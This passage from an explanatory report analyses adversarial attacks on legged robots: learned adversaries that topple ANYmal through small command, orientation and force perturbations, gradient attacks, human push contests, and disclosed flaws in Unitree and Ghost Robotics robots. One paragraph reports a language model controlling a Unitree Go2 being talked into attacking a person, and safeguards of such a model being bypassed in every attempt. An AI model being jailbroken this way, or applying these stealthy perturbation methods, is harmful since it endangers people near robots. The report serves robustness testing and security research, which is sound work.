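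The worst-case argument is the better of the two, but it is incomplete. A successful attack proves that a dangerous sequence of perturbations exists within the limits. A manufacturer deciding whether to let a heavy robot walk among people would want to know that, but would also want to know how often similar sequences occur naturally, which the attack does not measure. That frequency is irrelevant if an attacker applies the perturbations deliberately.

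### What an intruder could reach

Sabouri's survey of the cybersecurity of four-legged robots covers 130 publications. By Sabouri's count, about 15 of them tested such robots directly. Much of the rest comes from work on cars, drones and industrial machines. The survey sorts attackers into three tiers. Those in the lowest tier use known flaws and default passwords from a distance. Those in the middle tier work nearby and can interfere with wireless links and sensors. Those in the top tier have access to the robot's firmware or supply chain and know how the robot moves.

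Commands are the easiest channel to reach because they usually travel to the robot over a wireless link. In October 2025, Spain's national cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, reported vulnerabilities in the Vision 60, a four-legged robot that armed forces use (*Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60*). The link between the robot and its control tablet had neither encryption nor authentication, so an outsider could have taken full control.

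A second notice, INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026), reported three more flaws in July 2026. One would let anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi network steer it and manage sensors such as its lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Neither notice lists a fix. Managing the sensors would not by itself let an attacker feed chosen errors into the robot's tilt estimate, which is the second of Shi and colleagues' channels.

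When a language model sits above the walking controller, whoever can manipulate the model with words can reach the command channel, and so may not need to break in. *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека* (Antipov, 2026) reports a demonstration at the Black Hat security conference in which a Unitree Go2 robot dog attacked a person after people had only talked to it. Sabouri also cites researchers who got past the safeguards of a language model controlling a Go2 in every attempt.

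The estimated orientation and the motor signals are inside the robot's own computers, which researchers have gained access to on some commercial machines. *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes flaws that gave a researcher complete control of the computer that runs a two-legged robot's walking. Unitree has since released firmware that reportedly blocks the attack (Modern Robotics & A.I., *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers*, 2026). *The Dark Side Of Unitree Robot Dogs* (Posch, 2026) reports that Benn Jordan found a flaw in a four-legged Unitree robot that let him run his own commands on its software.

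Attackers can interfere with terrain perception from outside the robot. Sabouri cites tests on driving software in which attackers hid 90% of an obstacle's lidar points, with a success rate of 92.7%. Those tests used cars' sensors and stationary targets, and Sabouri expects lower rates on a robot whose sensor bobs with every step. The survey assumes that the attacker cannot touch the robot while it works, so it does not cover external forces.

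Attackers can exploit most known flaws of this kind without touching the machine. Modern Robotics & A.I. describes a new database of weaknesses in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. Of 1,134 assessed entries, 897 could be attacked over a network or from nearby, and only eight required physical contact. The group behind the database judged that 81 of the robot entries could seriously affect physical safety, but stresses that this is its own analysis and that nobody has proven such attacks.

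Very little of this concerns ANYmal, the robot in the main study. Sabouri found no disclosed flaws in it, but also no published independent audit and few public details about its security. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which of its channels an intruder could reach.

### Why would an intruder bother to be subtle?

An intruder with full control of the robot does not need a carefully timed sequence of perturbations, because they can command it to walk off a ledge. Sabouri warns that an emergency stop in the middle of a stride may also cause an uncontrolled fall, and the emergency stop is among the commands that the 2026 flaws in the Vision 60 exposed. For most attackers, training an adversary in a simulator would take far more work than sending a single command to get the same result.

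Subtlety would matter to an attacker with only partial access. According to INCIBE, another of the 2026 flaws could let an intruder with a modified app join a session alongside the real operator and partially interact with the robot, without disconnecting the operator or being noticed. Such an intruder might be able to nudge the robot but not take it over.

Keeping commands within the robot's normal range would also help an attacker make the fall look like an accident. A robot that rejects commands outside that range will still accept every command in an attack like that of Shi and colleagues, and investigators will find only ordinary speeds and turns in the log. Automatic monitoring may not help much. Sabouri cites a standard statistical test that caught only 35% to 75% of attacks that replay old signals, with a false alarm rate of 5%. Nobody has shown that these detection rates also apply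 to perturbations timed to a gait.

Sabouri describes a hypothetical attack of this sort on a Go2 climbing stairs. The intruder, who already has lasting access to the robot's internal network, slightly alters the lidar data, delays the operator's video by 150 milliseconds and disturbs the joint commands a little, keeping each change too small to set off an alarm. Someone with that much access might well be able to do something simpler, so the only reason to keep the changes small is to stay hidden.

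Partial access also weakens the attack. Perturbing the commands alone, within the limits, did not topple the robot running the perceptive field policy, so a hidden intruder who could reach only the commands would probably fail against a controller that robust. They would need a second channel, but an intruder with deep enough software access to change the orientation estimate would not need a subtle attack. Perturbing the commands alone might still topple a robot with a less robust controller.

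Timing is also a problem. The adversary of Shi and colleagues received the robot's state at every control step. Sabouri puts the acceptable delay for ordinary handheld control at 50 to 200 milliseconds, or 2.5 to 10 control steps, so an intruder using such a link would act on old information. A slow attack might still work despite the delay, but Shi and colleagues report no test of this.

### Sound, magnets and motion sensors

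An attacker can corrupt the orientation estimate without entering the software by disturbing the sensor. Many small gyroscopes contain a vibrating structure, and sound at the right pitch can shake it and corrupt the reading. *Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors* found that some gyroscopes popular in commercial drones resonate at audible frequencies. Discover reports that seven of the 15 types in the study were affected.

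The researchers attached the speaker to the drone, which a real attacker could hardly do. One of them told CIO that a 140-decibel source could affect a vulnerable drone from about 40 metres away, but that the main problem would be aiming the sound and tracking the drone. *Injected and Delivered* (2018), which aimed to steer devices through their motion sensors as well as disrupt them, assumes a range of several metres and an attacker who has already studied an identical device.

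The closest reported case to a walking robot falling under a sound attack comes from the conference talk *Sonic Gun to Smart Devices*, which describes a self-balancing vehicle that lost its balance as soon as the sound beam hit it. Tom's Guide reports that toy robots spun and fell over in the same tests. No one appears to have published a test of sound against a full-sized four-legged robot. *Towards Robust and Secure Embodied AI* (2025) nevertheless lists IMU spoofing as a significant threat to robots and names humanoid walking among the uses of IMUs.

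A small gyroscope error can grow into a large error in the tilt estimate, because the estimator adds up rotation over time. A false rotation of one degree per second would make the estimate drift by three degrees in three seconds if nothing corrected it, though the accelerometers and the movement of the legs normally do so at least in part. Enough false readings to disrupt its control will crash a drone, but the attack of Shi and colleagues requires an error of the right size and direction that follows the robot's movements for as long as the attack lasts. Nobody has shown that sound can produce such an error in a walking robot.

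Physical interference with other sensors has become more precise. *PhantomTac* (2026) disturbs magnetic touch sensors with small magnetic tags left on objects that a robot will handle, and *GhostTac* (2026) disturbs them without contact, through electromagnetic interference. Neither attack needs access to the robot's software, but both target touch sensing in robot hands, so they do not apply directly to walking.

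A timing disturbance has caused at least one robot to fall in research. *SoK* recounts how tiny delays in the computer of a small humanoid, the ROBOTIS OP3, made its balance controller miss its deadlines, and the robot fell. The OP3 has two legs rather than four, and the delays came from competition for the processor, not from a chosen sequence of perturbations.

Outside research, no one is publicly known to have toppled a legged robot with a sequence of small perturbations. The reports from 2025 and 2026 describe flaws that researchers disclosed and attacks that they staged. Both INCIBE notices on the Vision 60 mark exploitation as "No". The official record of the most serious flaw, INCIBE's *Improper Authentication vulnerability in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025), includes a US government entry that listed exploitation as "none" in October 2025. However, a successful attack of this kind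 would look like a stumble, so the lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that none has happened.

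## Training an adversary to find a sequence that topples the robot

The simplest way to look for a dangerous sequence of perturbations is to try many at random in a simulator. An adversary that attacks the perceptive field policy by altering only the commands and the estimated orientation has to choose six values at every control step, or 1,500 for five seconds of walking. Shi and colleagues consider naive search too inefficient in so many dimensions.

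Searching works well when a few numbers describe the test. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) presents a method that looks for failures of a four-legged robot in scenarios described by three numbers, including the sideways velocity and the turning rate. The method runs 10 random scenarios, fits a model that predicts how badly the robot will do in others, and uses the predictions to choose 20 more. The model identified two symmetrical groups of failures, although a failure here meant following the commanded velocity badly, not necessarily falling. Thirty runs are about enough to try every combination of three values for each of three numbers, but no feasible number of runs could do the same for 1,500 numbers.

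Each attempt in a random search also provides very little information. Nearly every run ends with the robot still standing, and that result doesn't show which sequence came closest to toppling it. Even a successful sequence may work only once, because the same perturbations will arrive at different points in the stride if the robot starts from a different posture.

### The walking controller becomes part of the simulated world

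Shi and colleagues replaced the search with reinforcement learning, the same trial-and-error method used to train the walking controller. The controller's weights stay fixed while the adversary learns. At each control step, the adversary receives the controller's observations and outputs a perturbation within the limits. The controller responds, the simulator moves the robot, and the adversary receives a score. PPO then adjusts the adversary's weights to raise its expected total score.

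A frozen controller behaves, from the adversary's side, like one more piece of physics. For an attack on the observations, this can be written as

$$\hat{P}(s' \mid s, \delta) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s+\delta)}\left[P(s' \mid s, a)\right]$$

where $P$ gives the probability that action $a$ takes the robot from state $s$ to state $s'$, and $\pi$ is the walking controller, which sees the state with the perturbation $\delta$ added. The adversary only ever experiences the left-hand side: it applies $\delta$ in state $s$ and the robot ends up in $s'$. It never has to separate the controller's part from the simulator's, which is why it can do without the controller's weights.

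Researchers trained adversaries this way before applying the idea to realistic four-legged robots. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists SA-RL, a black-box method from 2021, and PA-AD, a white-box method from 2022, both tested on the simplified bodies of the MuJoCo simulator.

The adversary has an advantage over blind search because it learns a rule. It gets a score at each of the 250 steps in a five-second run, instead of a single result for the whole run, and it can apply what it learns in one stride to similar strides later. The advantage doesn't come from having fewer numbers to find, since a neural network can easily have more than 1,500 weights.

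Shi and colleagues used small feed-forward networks as adversaries, with two hidden layers against the blind test policy and three against the perceptive field policy. The adversary is at a disadvantage against the perceptive field policy, which carries an internal memory from step to step that the adversary doesn't observe. The policy can therefore react differently even when the adversary's observations are the same.

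The adversary still has to run the real controller many times during training. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) removes this requirement for robot controllers in general. Its attacker needs only recordings of the task being done safely, which may come from a different controller. The attacker uses these to train a stand-in policy and a model of the safety constraints, then searches at every step for a perturbation that works on the stand-in. It must still be able to read and alter the robot's observations while the robot is running.

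### What earns the adversary points

The adversary's weights $\theta_{adv}$ are chosen to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\left(-\mathbb{1}_{alive} + r_t^{aux}\right)\right] - \lambda \prod_i \lVert \theta_{adv}^i \rVert_\infty$$

The term $-\mathbb{1}_{alive}$ subtracts one point for every step the robot survives. The discount factor $\gamma$ gives later scores less weight. The last term, weighted by $\lambda$, keeps the attack smooth.

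The survival penalty gives the adversary a higher return for an early fall than for a late one. Suppose, for illustration, that $\gamma$ is 0.99 and that every step before the fall scores −1.1. The adversary's discounted total is then −110 if the robot never falls, −101 if it falls after five seconds, and −43 if it falls after one second.

On its own, this penalty gives an untrained adversary little to work with. Its first perturbations hardly ever cause a fall, so it loses the same number of points in every run. The auxiliary reward $r_t^{aux}$ distinguishes between runs in which the robot survives:

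$$r_t^{aux} = c_{orient}\, g_z + c_{shake}\,(\omega_x^2 + \omega_y^2) + c_{torque} \sum_j \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\frac{|\tau_j|}{\tau_{\lim,j}} - 1\right)$$

The first term rewards tilting the robot away from upright. It uses $g_z$, the component of gravity along the vertical axis of the robot's base, which is −1 when the robot is upright, 0 when it is on its side and 1 when it is upside down. The second term rewards shaking, measured by the speeds $\omega_x$ and $\omega_y$ at which the base rolls and pitches. The third adds up how far each joint's torque $\tau_j$ exceeds its limit $\tau_{\lim,j}$, as a fraction of that limit. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so a joint within its limit adds nothing.

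To find falls, Shi and colleagues set $c_{orient}$ to 0.1, $c_{shake}$ to 0.05, $c_{torque}$ to 5.0 and the survival penalty to 1.0. The table compares an upright, motionless robot with one on its side, rolling at 2 radians per second and exceeding one joint's torque limit by 10%. The second robot still counts as surviving because it has not yet triggered a failure.

| Term | Upright and still | On its side, rolling, one joint overloaded |
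| --- | --- | --- |
| Survival | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Orientation | 0.1 × (−1) = −0.1 | 0.1 × 0 = 0 |
| Shaking | 0.05 × 0 = 0 | 0.05 × 2² = 0.2 |
| Torque | 5.0 × 0 = 0 | 5.0 × 0.1 = 0.5 |
| Total for the step | −1.1 | −0.3 |

Both scores are negative, so the adversary still does better if the run ends. But −0.3 is clearly better than −1.1, so PPO can reinforce the actions that led to it long before the robot first falls.

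The weights need care because they can reward the adversary for straining the robot indefinitely instead of toppling it. If one joint goes more than 20% over its limit, the torque term alone outweighs the survival penalty, and the adversary gains points for as long as the robot stays up with that motor overloaded. The adversary trained with these weights evidently did not learn to do this, since it made the robot fall.

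### Why the attack has to be smooth

Without the last term of the objective, the adversaries tended to switch back and forth between the largest positive and largest negative perturbations, which engineers call bang-bang control. This is often the best strategy under a size limit, because if a push to the left helps topple the robot at some moment, a harder push usually helps more. The timed force in the spring example works the same way. Real tilt errors rarely flip sign, so a fall under a bang-bang attack would be weak evidence about normal operation.

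The smoothness term limits how much the adversary's output can change when its input changes. For one layer of a network, the infinity norm is the largest sum of absolute weights leading into any single unit. A unit with weights of 1 and −2, for example, has a sum of 3. If every input to the layer changes by at most 0.1, that unit changes by at most 0.3. Activation functions such as ReLU never enlarge a difference, so the bounds of successive layers multiply:

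$$\lVert \mu(s) - \mu(s') \rVert_\infty \;\le\; \prod_i \lVert \theta_{adv}^i \rVert_\infty \; \lVert s - s' \rVert_\infty$$

Here $\mu(s)$ is the perturbation that the adversary chooses in state $s$. If a network has two layers with norms of 3 and 2, and no observation changes by more than 0.1, the first layer's outputs change by at most 0.3 and the final output by at most 0.6. The product of the norms, 6, is the largest possible magnification. If training halves both norms, the product falls to 1.5 and the same change in the observations changes the output by at most 0.15.

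Penalising the product therefore discourages sudden reversals but doesn't rule them out. The bound concerns changes in the robot's state, some of which are abrupt, such as the jump in a joint's speed that can occur when its foot hits the ground. The bound can also be very loose, since it assumes the worst combination of inputs at every layer. These limitations are a good reason for the separate cap on the rate of change in the attack on the perceptive field policy.

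Shi and colleagues show one attack sequence with the smoothness term and one without it. Both made the controller fail in simulation, so smoothness did not prevent the attack in that case. They do not report how the success rate changes with $\lambda$. A very large $\lambda$ would presumably make the adversary's output close to a constant push.

### Should the adversary just minimise the walker's reward?

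A more obvious way to reward an adversary is to reverse the sign of the walking controller's own reward. The adversary then gains whatever the walker loses, which makes the contest zero-sum. Because this design needs no hand-picked weights, *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) uses it in AGMR, an attack on simulated four-legged robots.

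An adversary can lower many terms of a walking reward, such as those for velocity tracking and torque, without making the robot fall. Shi and colleagues tested the zero-sum design and then removed parts of their own reward one at a time.

| Adversary's reward | Training iterations to converge | Did the robot fall? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proposed reward | 240 | Yes |
| Zero-sum | 320 | No |
| No survival penalty | 280 | No |
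| No orientation or shaking terms | 650 | Yes |
| No torque term | 720 | Yes |

The zero-sum adversary, which gains whatever reward the walker loses, made the robot track velocity poorly and use high torques. Shi and colleagues explain that the walker receives zero reward after a fall but penalties for walking badly. For example, if an attacked walker scores −0.2 per step with 200 steps left, the adversary earns 40 more points if the robot keeps stumbling and none if it falls now.

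Removing the survival penalty probably fails for much the same reason. The adversary is then rewarded for tilting, shaking and straining the robot, and a fall would end that reward. The other two rows show that the auxiliary terms mostly affect training speed. Without them, training took about three times as long, but the adversary still found a fall. The table gives one result per design and no spread over repeated runs, so the gap between 650 and 720 means little.

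The explanation depends on the sign of the walker's reward, though. If the attacked walker still scored +0.5 per step, a zero-sum adversary would lose 100 points over another 200 steps of bad walking, so it would do better to make the robot fall immediately. In AGMR, the walker earns 0.3 points for each metre per second of forward speed, up to 4 m/s, and loses a small amount for torque. Its average reward stayed positive even under attack, between 0.49 and 0.70, and the robot fell in some runs. A zero-sum adversary can therefore topple a robot if the walking reward stays positive under attack, but the test designer has to check this first. Rewarding the adversary directly for causing the failure avoids the problem.

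A related argument comes from image recognition. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023) shows that the usual zero-sum method of training classifiers against attacks loses its guarantees. Robey's thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), traces the problem to the abrupt change between a right and a wrong classification. Gradient methods cannot handle that change directly, so they use a smooth substitute, and the proof shows that attacker and defender then need different objectives. A fall is similarly all or nothing, and the walking reward is a rather poor substitute for it. But the proof concerns classifiers, so the ablation is more direct evidence for walking robots.

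Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, take a middle course with the Unitree G1, a two-legged robot. Their adversary earns points for a fall, for roll and pitch, for shaking and for vertical movement of the base:

$$R^{adv} = c_1 \mathbb{1}_{fall} + c_2(\theta_r^2 + \theta_p^2) + c_3(\omega_x^2 + \omega_y^2) + c_4 v_z^2$$

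Here $\theta_r$ and $\theta_p$ are the roll and pitch angles and $v_z$ is the vertical speed. Training maximises the adversary's expected total reward minus the walker's, so reducing the walker's reward still counts, alongside a separate safety goal. The adversary has the same smoothness penalty as that of Shi and colleagues, plus a fixed penalty for every step at which it attacks, so it learns to attack selectively. In one simulated run, it did not attack on flat ground, then toppled the robot with a few perturbations as the robot prepared to climb stairs. It also attacked more often on difficult terrain, and more often during dancing than during simple walking.

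The penalty for attacking must be neither too low nor too high. When Zhang, Cao and colleagues raised it far enough, the adversary attacked too rarely to provide useful training for the walker. Unlike an outside attacker, this adversary also received information available only in simulation and could alter the motors' stiffness, damping and torque as well as the robot's readings.

### One strategy per training run

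Each adversary that Shi and colleagues trained settled on one particular way of attacking, although a controller may have several weaknesses. Starting again from different random weights can produce a different attack, but gives no control over which one. Changing the reward offers some control. They trained three adversaries to perturb the commands and the estimated orientation, with these weights:

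| Failure sought | Survival penalty | Torque weight | Orientation weight | Shaking weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fall | 1.0 | 5.0 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Self-collision | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overloaded motor | 1.0 | 20.0 | 0 | 0 |

In the overload setting, with a weight of 20, one joint that is 5% over its limit cancels the survival penalty, and at 10% the adversary gains a point per step. With this setting, the adversary found the one-footed landing that overloaded a knee motor. The adversary can gain reward by keeping the robot up, but that does no harm here because the test is meant to find strain on the motor.

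The self-collision setting has no reward for collisions. Only the survival penalty remains, so any event that ends the run counts equally, and the adversary happened to find the collision between the base and a front leg. This result shows that the survival penalty can be enough to find a failure, but the weights give only indirect control over which failure the adversary finds. Testing for a particular collision would require adding a term for it, and no set of weights guarantees that the adversary will find every weakness.

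A newer approach uses AI agents to write the attacks as programs, to make them more varied. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), a coordinating agent gives the attackers different roles against a humanoid robot, such as falsifying motion-sensor readings or injecting commands, and revises the roles based on how well the defence copes. After the defence learned to handle false motion-sensor readings, the attackers tried a slow drift that stayed below its alarm threshold. Some attacks made the robot fall, while others only sent it off its route. Anything that stops the robot from completing its mission counts as a success, so the goal is wider than that of an adversary trained to cause falls.

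### Using the controller's gradients

The simplest white-box attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), adds

$$\delta = \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_s J(s, a)\right)$$

to the observation. Here $J$ measures how far the controller's output moves from its normal action $a$, and the gradient $\nabla_s J$ shows which way to shift each reading to move it further. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every reading shifts by the full limit $\epsilon$, up or down. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats this in smaller steps and brings the result back within the limit each time.

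Both methods are quick but greedy, and the robot may easily recover from the action that differs most from its normal one. They also produce bang-bang perturbations by design, since each reading can jump from one extreme to the other whenever its gradient changes sign.

Three attacks from 2025 try to improve on them. *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents DAPGD, an attack for the many policies that sample each action from a probability distribution. Shifting one sampled action may achieve little if a neighbouring action works just as well, so DAPGD shifts the whole distribution. In tests on a simulated race car, which has two controls, speed and steering, it cut the car's reward by an average of 18.67% more than the best rival attack. Most of that average comes from one task, where the advantage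 was about 45%, compared with about 6% and 5% in the other two. These results don't show how well the method would work on a legged robot.

AGMR combines gradients with reinforcement learning. The gradient sets the direction in which each reading moves, and a trained network, the mask, selects the most important readings to move further. Training the mask on the walker's long-term reward lets the attack partly account for later effects. The paper's formula gives the important readings between 50% and 73% of the limit and the others the rest, a milder emphasis than in the text, which describes the first share as approaching 100%.

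The tests used a simulated ANYmal running at about 3.7 m/s, with ten runs of up to four seconds on each terrain. The attack could change each reading by at most 0.125, including the joint angles, which Shi and colleagues did not perturb. For the joint angles, that is about 7 degrees if the unit is radians.

| Attack | Falls on flat ground | Falls on hills | Falls among obstacles | Speed on flat ground |
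| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.70 m/s |
| Random noise | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3.69 m/s |
| FGSM | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3.65 m/s |
| PGD | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3.09 m/s |
| DI²-FGSM (FGSM with varied inputs) | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2.85 m/s |
| AGMR | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2.16 m/s |

The gradient attacks clearly did more damage than random noise of the same size. AGMR slowed the robot most, but it caused only two more falls than DI²-FGSM in 30 runs, a difference that could easily be chance.

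The third method, STAR, comes from the same group. Zhang and colleagues keep AGMR's mask and zero-sum reward and add terms meant to push the robot into a wider range of states. They tested STAR on simulated ANYmal and Aliengo robots. On ANYmal, it caused a fall about every 1.3 seconds (134 control steps), compared with about every 1.6 seconds for DI²-FGSM and roughly every 34 seconds for random noise. The Aliengo results are harder to interpret because that robot already fell about every 2.2 seconds without any attack.

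STAR's perturbations concentrated on the readings for body orientation and the front legs, and they rose and fell periodically. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this rhythm may follow the robot's steps. A learned attack may therefore be able to exploit weak moments in a four-legged gait, but they did not test whether the timing mattered.

The theory behind STAR is much weaker than the experiments. Its two theorems depend on the sum of the changes in the probabilities of all possible actions. Since probabilities sum to one, these changes cancel out and their sum is always zero. The condition stated as necessary in the first theorem therefore holds for every attack, and the condition stated as sufficient in the second holds only if the attack changes nothing.

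White-box access allows attacks that need no training, such as FGSM and PGD, but the strongest results on legged robots still came from methods that also learned from whole runs. A fair comparison with the adversary of Shi and colleagues would need the same controller, attack channels and limits on the size and rate of change of the perturbations. AGMR and STAR had no limit on the rate of change, and both were tested only in simulation, on simple controllers trained with a two-term reward.

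## What the attacks did in simulation and on a real robot

Shi and colleagues first attacked the blind test policy, which was the easier target. The adversary could apply up to 100 N along each horizontal axis, about a fifth of the robot's weight. Rudin and colleagues, whose code produced this controller, say they were not aiming for maximum robustness. Shi and colleagues also appear to have left out the random pushes normally used in training, because they later mention that there was "no perturbation randomization". The controller had therefore probably never been trained to recover from a push.

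Even so, only the learned adversary toppled it. The standard push tests caused no falls in 1,000 trials. If they caused falls more than about 0.3% of the time, at least one would very probably have occurred.

The adversary succeeded in every run, although it could push the robot only forwards, backwards and to one side. It could not rock the trunk by pushing left and right in turn, so it could only switch the sideways push on and off. The spring example shows why that may be enough. A force that alternates between $F$ and zero at the turning points eventually swings the trunk out to about $3.7\,F/k$, while a constant force never takes it beyond $1.73\,F/k$. The standard tests used the same range of directions, so the adversary had no advantage over them in that respect.

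Total momentum does not explain the difference either. In the impact test, a 100 N push lasting 0.2 seconds changes a 50 kg robot's velocity by 0.4 m/s along each axis, whereas Rudin and colleagues' usual training pushes change it by up to 1 m/s. An adversary that pushes throughout the run can deliver far more momentum, but so can a constant push, and the constant-push test caused no falls.

Shi and colleagues trained a similar controller that also used terrain data, applying random forces of up to 100 N that changed five times a second. It withstood larger forces than a controller trained without random forces, but it still failed against an adversary limited to 100 N.

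Shi and colleagues also tested the adversary on a controller with a known weakness. They trained a version of the blind test policy only on forces within 45 degrees of its forward-backward axis, which left it weak against sideways pushes. The adversary learned to push it over sideways, but only in one direction, although the controller was weak in both. A single attack can therefore reveal a real weakness and miss the same weakness on the other side.

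### Three degrees on the real ANYmal

In the hardware test, Shi and colleagues attacked the perceptive field policy and let the adversary alter only the commands and the estimated orientation. They left out forces because nobody can reproduce a chosen sequence of forces accurately on a real robot. The commands stayed within 0.5 m/s and 0.5 rad/s, well below the 1.2 m/s walking speed and 3 rad/s turning rate that Miki and colleagues measured for this controller.

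The adversary learned its attack in simulation. Shi and colleagues then ran the same test on a simulated and a real ANYmal, both on flat ground. Both robots lost their balance with orientation errors of up to 3 degrees but stayed up when the researchers scaled the errors down to at most 2 degrees.

The simulated robot fell completely. To protect the hardware, the researchers stopped the real robot's run before the robot reached the ground. That run therefore shows gait instability, with growing tilt and loss of control, but not a completed fall, and the robot might have recovered at the last moment.

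Neither the paper nor Shi and colleagues' project page gives the number of hardware trials. One success is enough to prove that the attack can work on a real robot, but it is very weak evidence of how often it does. If the attack worked in a single trial, the true success rate could be as low as 5% at 95% confidence. Three successes in three trials would raise that lower bound to 37%, and ten in ten to 74%. The run at 2 degrees is even harder to interpret without a count, because a robot that stays up once might fall the next time.

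The agreement between simulation and reality is still valuable, because learning programs often exploit errors in a simulator. When Miki and colleagues trained the perceptive field policy, their first simulated stairs had slightly sloping risers. The controller learned to exploit the slope and then did poorly on real stairs. An adversary could likewise have learned to exploit an error in how the simulator models contact between the feet and the floor, but the hardware run makes that unlikely for this attack. Shi and colleagues show joint movements from the simulated and real robots side by side, but give no numerical measure of how closely they match.

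The boundary between 2 and 3 degrees is imprecise. Shi and colleagues took an attack learned at 3 degrees and shrank its orientation errors. An adversary trained with a 2-degree limit from the start might have found a different sequence that works, so 2 degrees is not a proven safe level. The limit also applies to roll and pitch separately, so if both are wrong by 3 degrees, the total tilt error is about 4.2 degrees.

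In a separate indoor test, people physically disturbed the real robot on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, and it quickly lost its balance under the perceptive field policy. No adversary chose those disturbances, so this controller can fail to keep the robot balanced even without an attack, despite its record in the field.

### Any two channels, but no single one

Shi and colleagues trained seven adversaries against the perceptive field policy in simulation, one for each combination of the three attack channels.

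| Channels the adversary could use | Did the robot fall? |
| --- | --- |
| Commands | No |
| Orientation | No |
| Forces on the feet | No |
| Commands and orientation | Yes |
| Commands and forces | Yes |
| Orientation and forces | Yes |
| All three | Yes |

When the adversary combined commands and forces, the robot fell without any falsified sensor readings, so a perfect state estimator would not have prevented the fall. The robot also fell when the adversary combined false orientation readings with forces. No one had given it an awkward command, so a careful operator would not have prevented that fall. A manufacturer who removed one of the three types of perturbation would still leave the adversary with a pair that can make the robot fall.

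A likely explanation is that one disturbance leaves the robot close to falling and the other disrupts its recovery. For example, a sudden turn shifts the weight to one side, and a false tilt reading then makes the controller place the next foot too close. Shi and colleagues did not test this, which would require recording the perturbations in each channel and removing one of them for part of the attack.

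Two disturbances can also occur together without an attack. When Miki and colleagues sent the robot onto a slippery platform, its sliding feet caused errors in its position estimate, and these made its terrain map inaccurate. The robot stepped faster and kept its balance. So a slip and an estimation error together do not always make this controller fail, and the attack presumably depends on how they combine.

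Shi and colleagues conclude that attacks through several channels are stronger. This is partly true by construction, because an adversary with two channels can leave one unused, so in principle it can never do worse than an adversary with one. The two-channel adversary can also apply more total disturbance, because the limits on each channel stay the same when another is added. A more even comparison would tighten the limits as channels are added, or measure how far the limit on a single channel has to rise before that channel is enough.

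The three failures could also have occurred because the adversaries' training got stuck, and the table gives only one outcome per combination. The result would be more convincing if several adversaries, started from different random weights, had all failed with a single channel.

Above all, the result holds only within the chosen limits, which allowed only 15 N on a foot. With larger forces, a single channel is enough. Forces alone defeated the blind test policy, although it is a weaker controller and the pushes were on the robot's base. Another laboratory found the same on a different robot, a simulated Unitree Go2. In *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained an adversary to push this small robot at any point on the trunk, in any direction, with up to 50 N, about a third of its weight. With its ordinary controller and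 no added protection, the robot stayed safe in only 8 of 50 runs.

Two features of that experiment made failure more likely. Oh and colleagues counted a run as failed when a corner of the trunk came within 10 centimetres of the ground, which can happen before a fall. Their adversary also received each of the controller's actions before it selected a push, which the adversary of Shi and colleagues did not. However, they trained their adversary against a range of controllers, not only the one it attacked.

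False readings alone can also be enough, as they were in the AGMR attack on a much simpler controller for a simulated ANYmal. The rule that an attack needs two channels therefore describes one strong controller under mild limits.

### One hundred people with joysticks

Engineers usually look for a controller's weaknesses by hand, shoving the robot and watching what happens. To see how well people find weaknesses this way, Shi and colleagues held a small contest using the blind test policy. The simulated robot walked forward at 0.4 m/s on flat ground. Each participant used joysticks to push its base with up to 100 N along each axis, and to change its sideways command by up to 0.5 m/s and its turning command by up to 0.5 rad/s.

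One hundred volunteers with a background in robotics learned how to use the system and then had five minutes each to attack the robot. Three made it fall.

For comparison, Shi and colleagues trained an adversary under limits meant to match those of the human participants. It could change its output only five times a second, and it received no joint readings because the participants saw only the simulator's display.

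| Attacker | Average time before the fall | Average roll speed during the fall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Winner 1 | 4.0 s | 1.77 rad/s |
| Winner 2 | 5.8 s | 1.53 rad/s |
| Winner 3 | 11.5 s | 2.80 rad/s |
| Learned adversary | 1.38 s | 5.04 rad/s |

At five changes a second, the adversary can make only about seven decisions in 1.38 seconds, so its advantage over people can't come from moving the controls faster than a hand can.

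The comparison is still far from fair in other ways, most of all in practice time. Shi and colleagues do not say how many simulated robots this adversary trained on. If it used the same settings that Rudin and colleagues used to train their walkers, each update would draw on about 33 minutes of simulated walking, more than six times the practice each volunteer had. The 240 updates that an adversary needed in the reward experiment would come to about 131 hours, compared with a little over eight hours for all 100 volunteers together.

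The adversary also had better information than the human participants. Even without joint readings, it received the robot's tilt and speed as exact numbers 50 times a second, or at least each time it acted. Participants had to judge both from a moving picture and then react, which takes a noticeable fraction of a second. Because the robot's lean can double in 0.16 seconds, that delay alone could spoil a well-chosen push.

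The human times in the table cover only the three people who toppled the robot, not the 97 who failed, so the adversary is being compared with the best of the group. It still toppled the robot about three times as fast as the quickest of the three.

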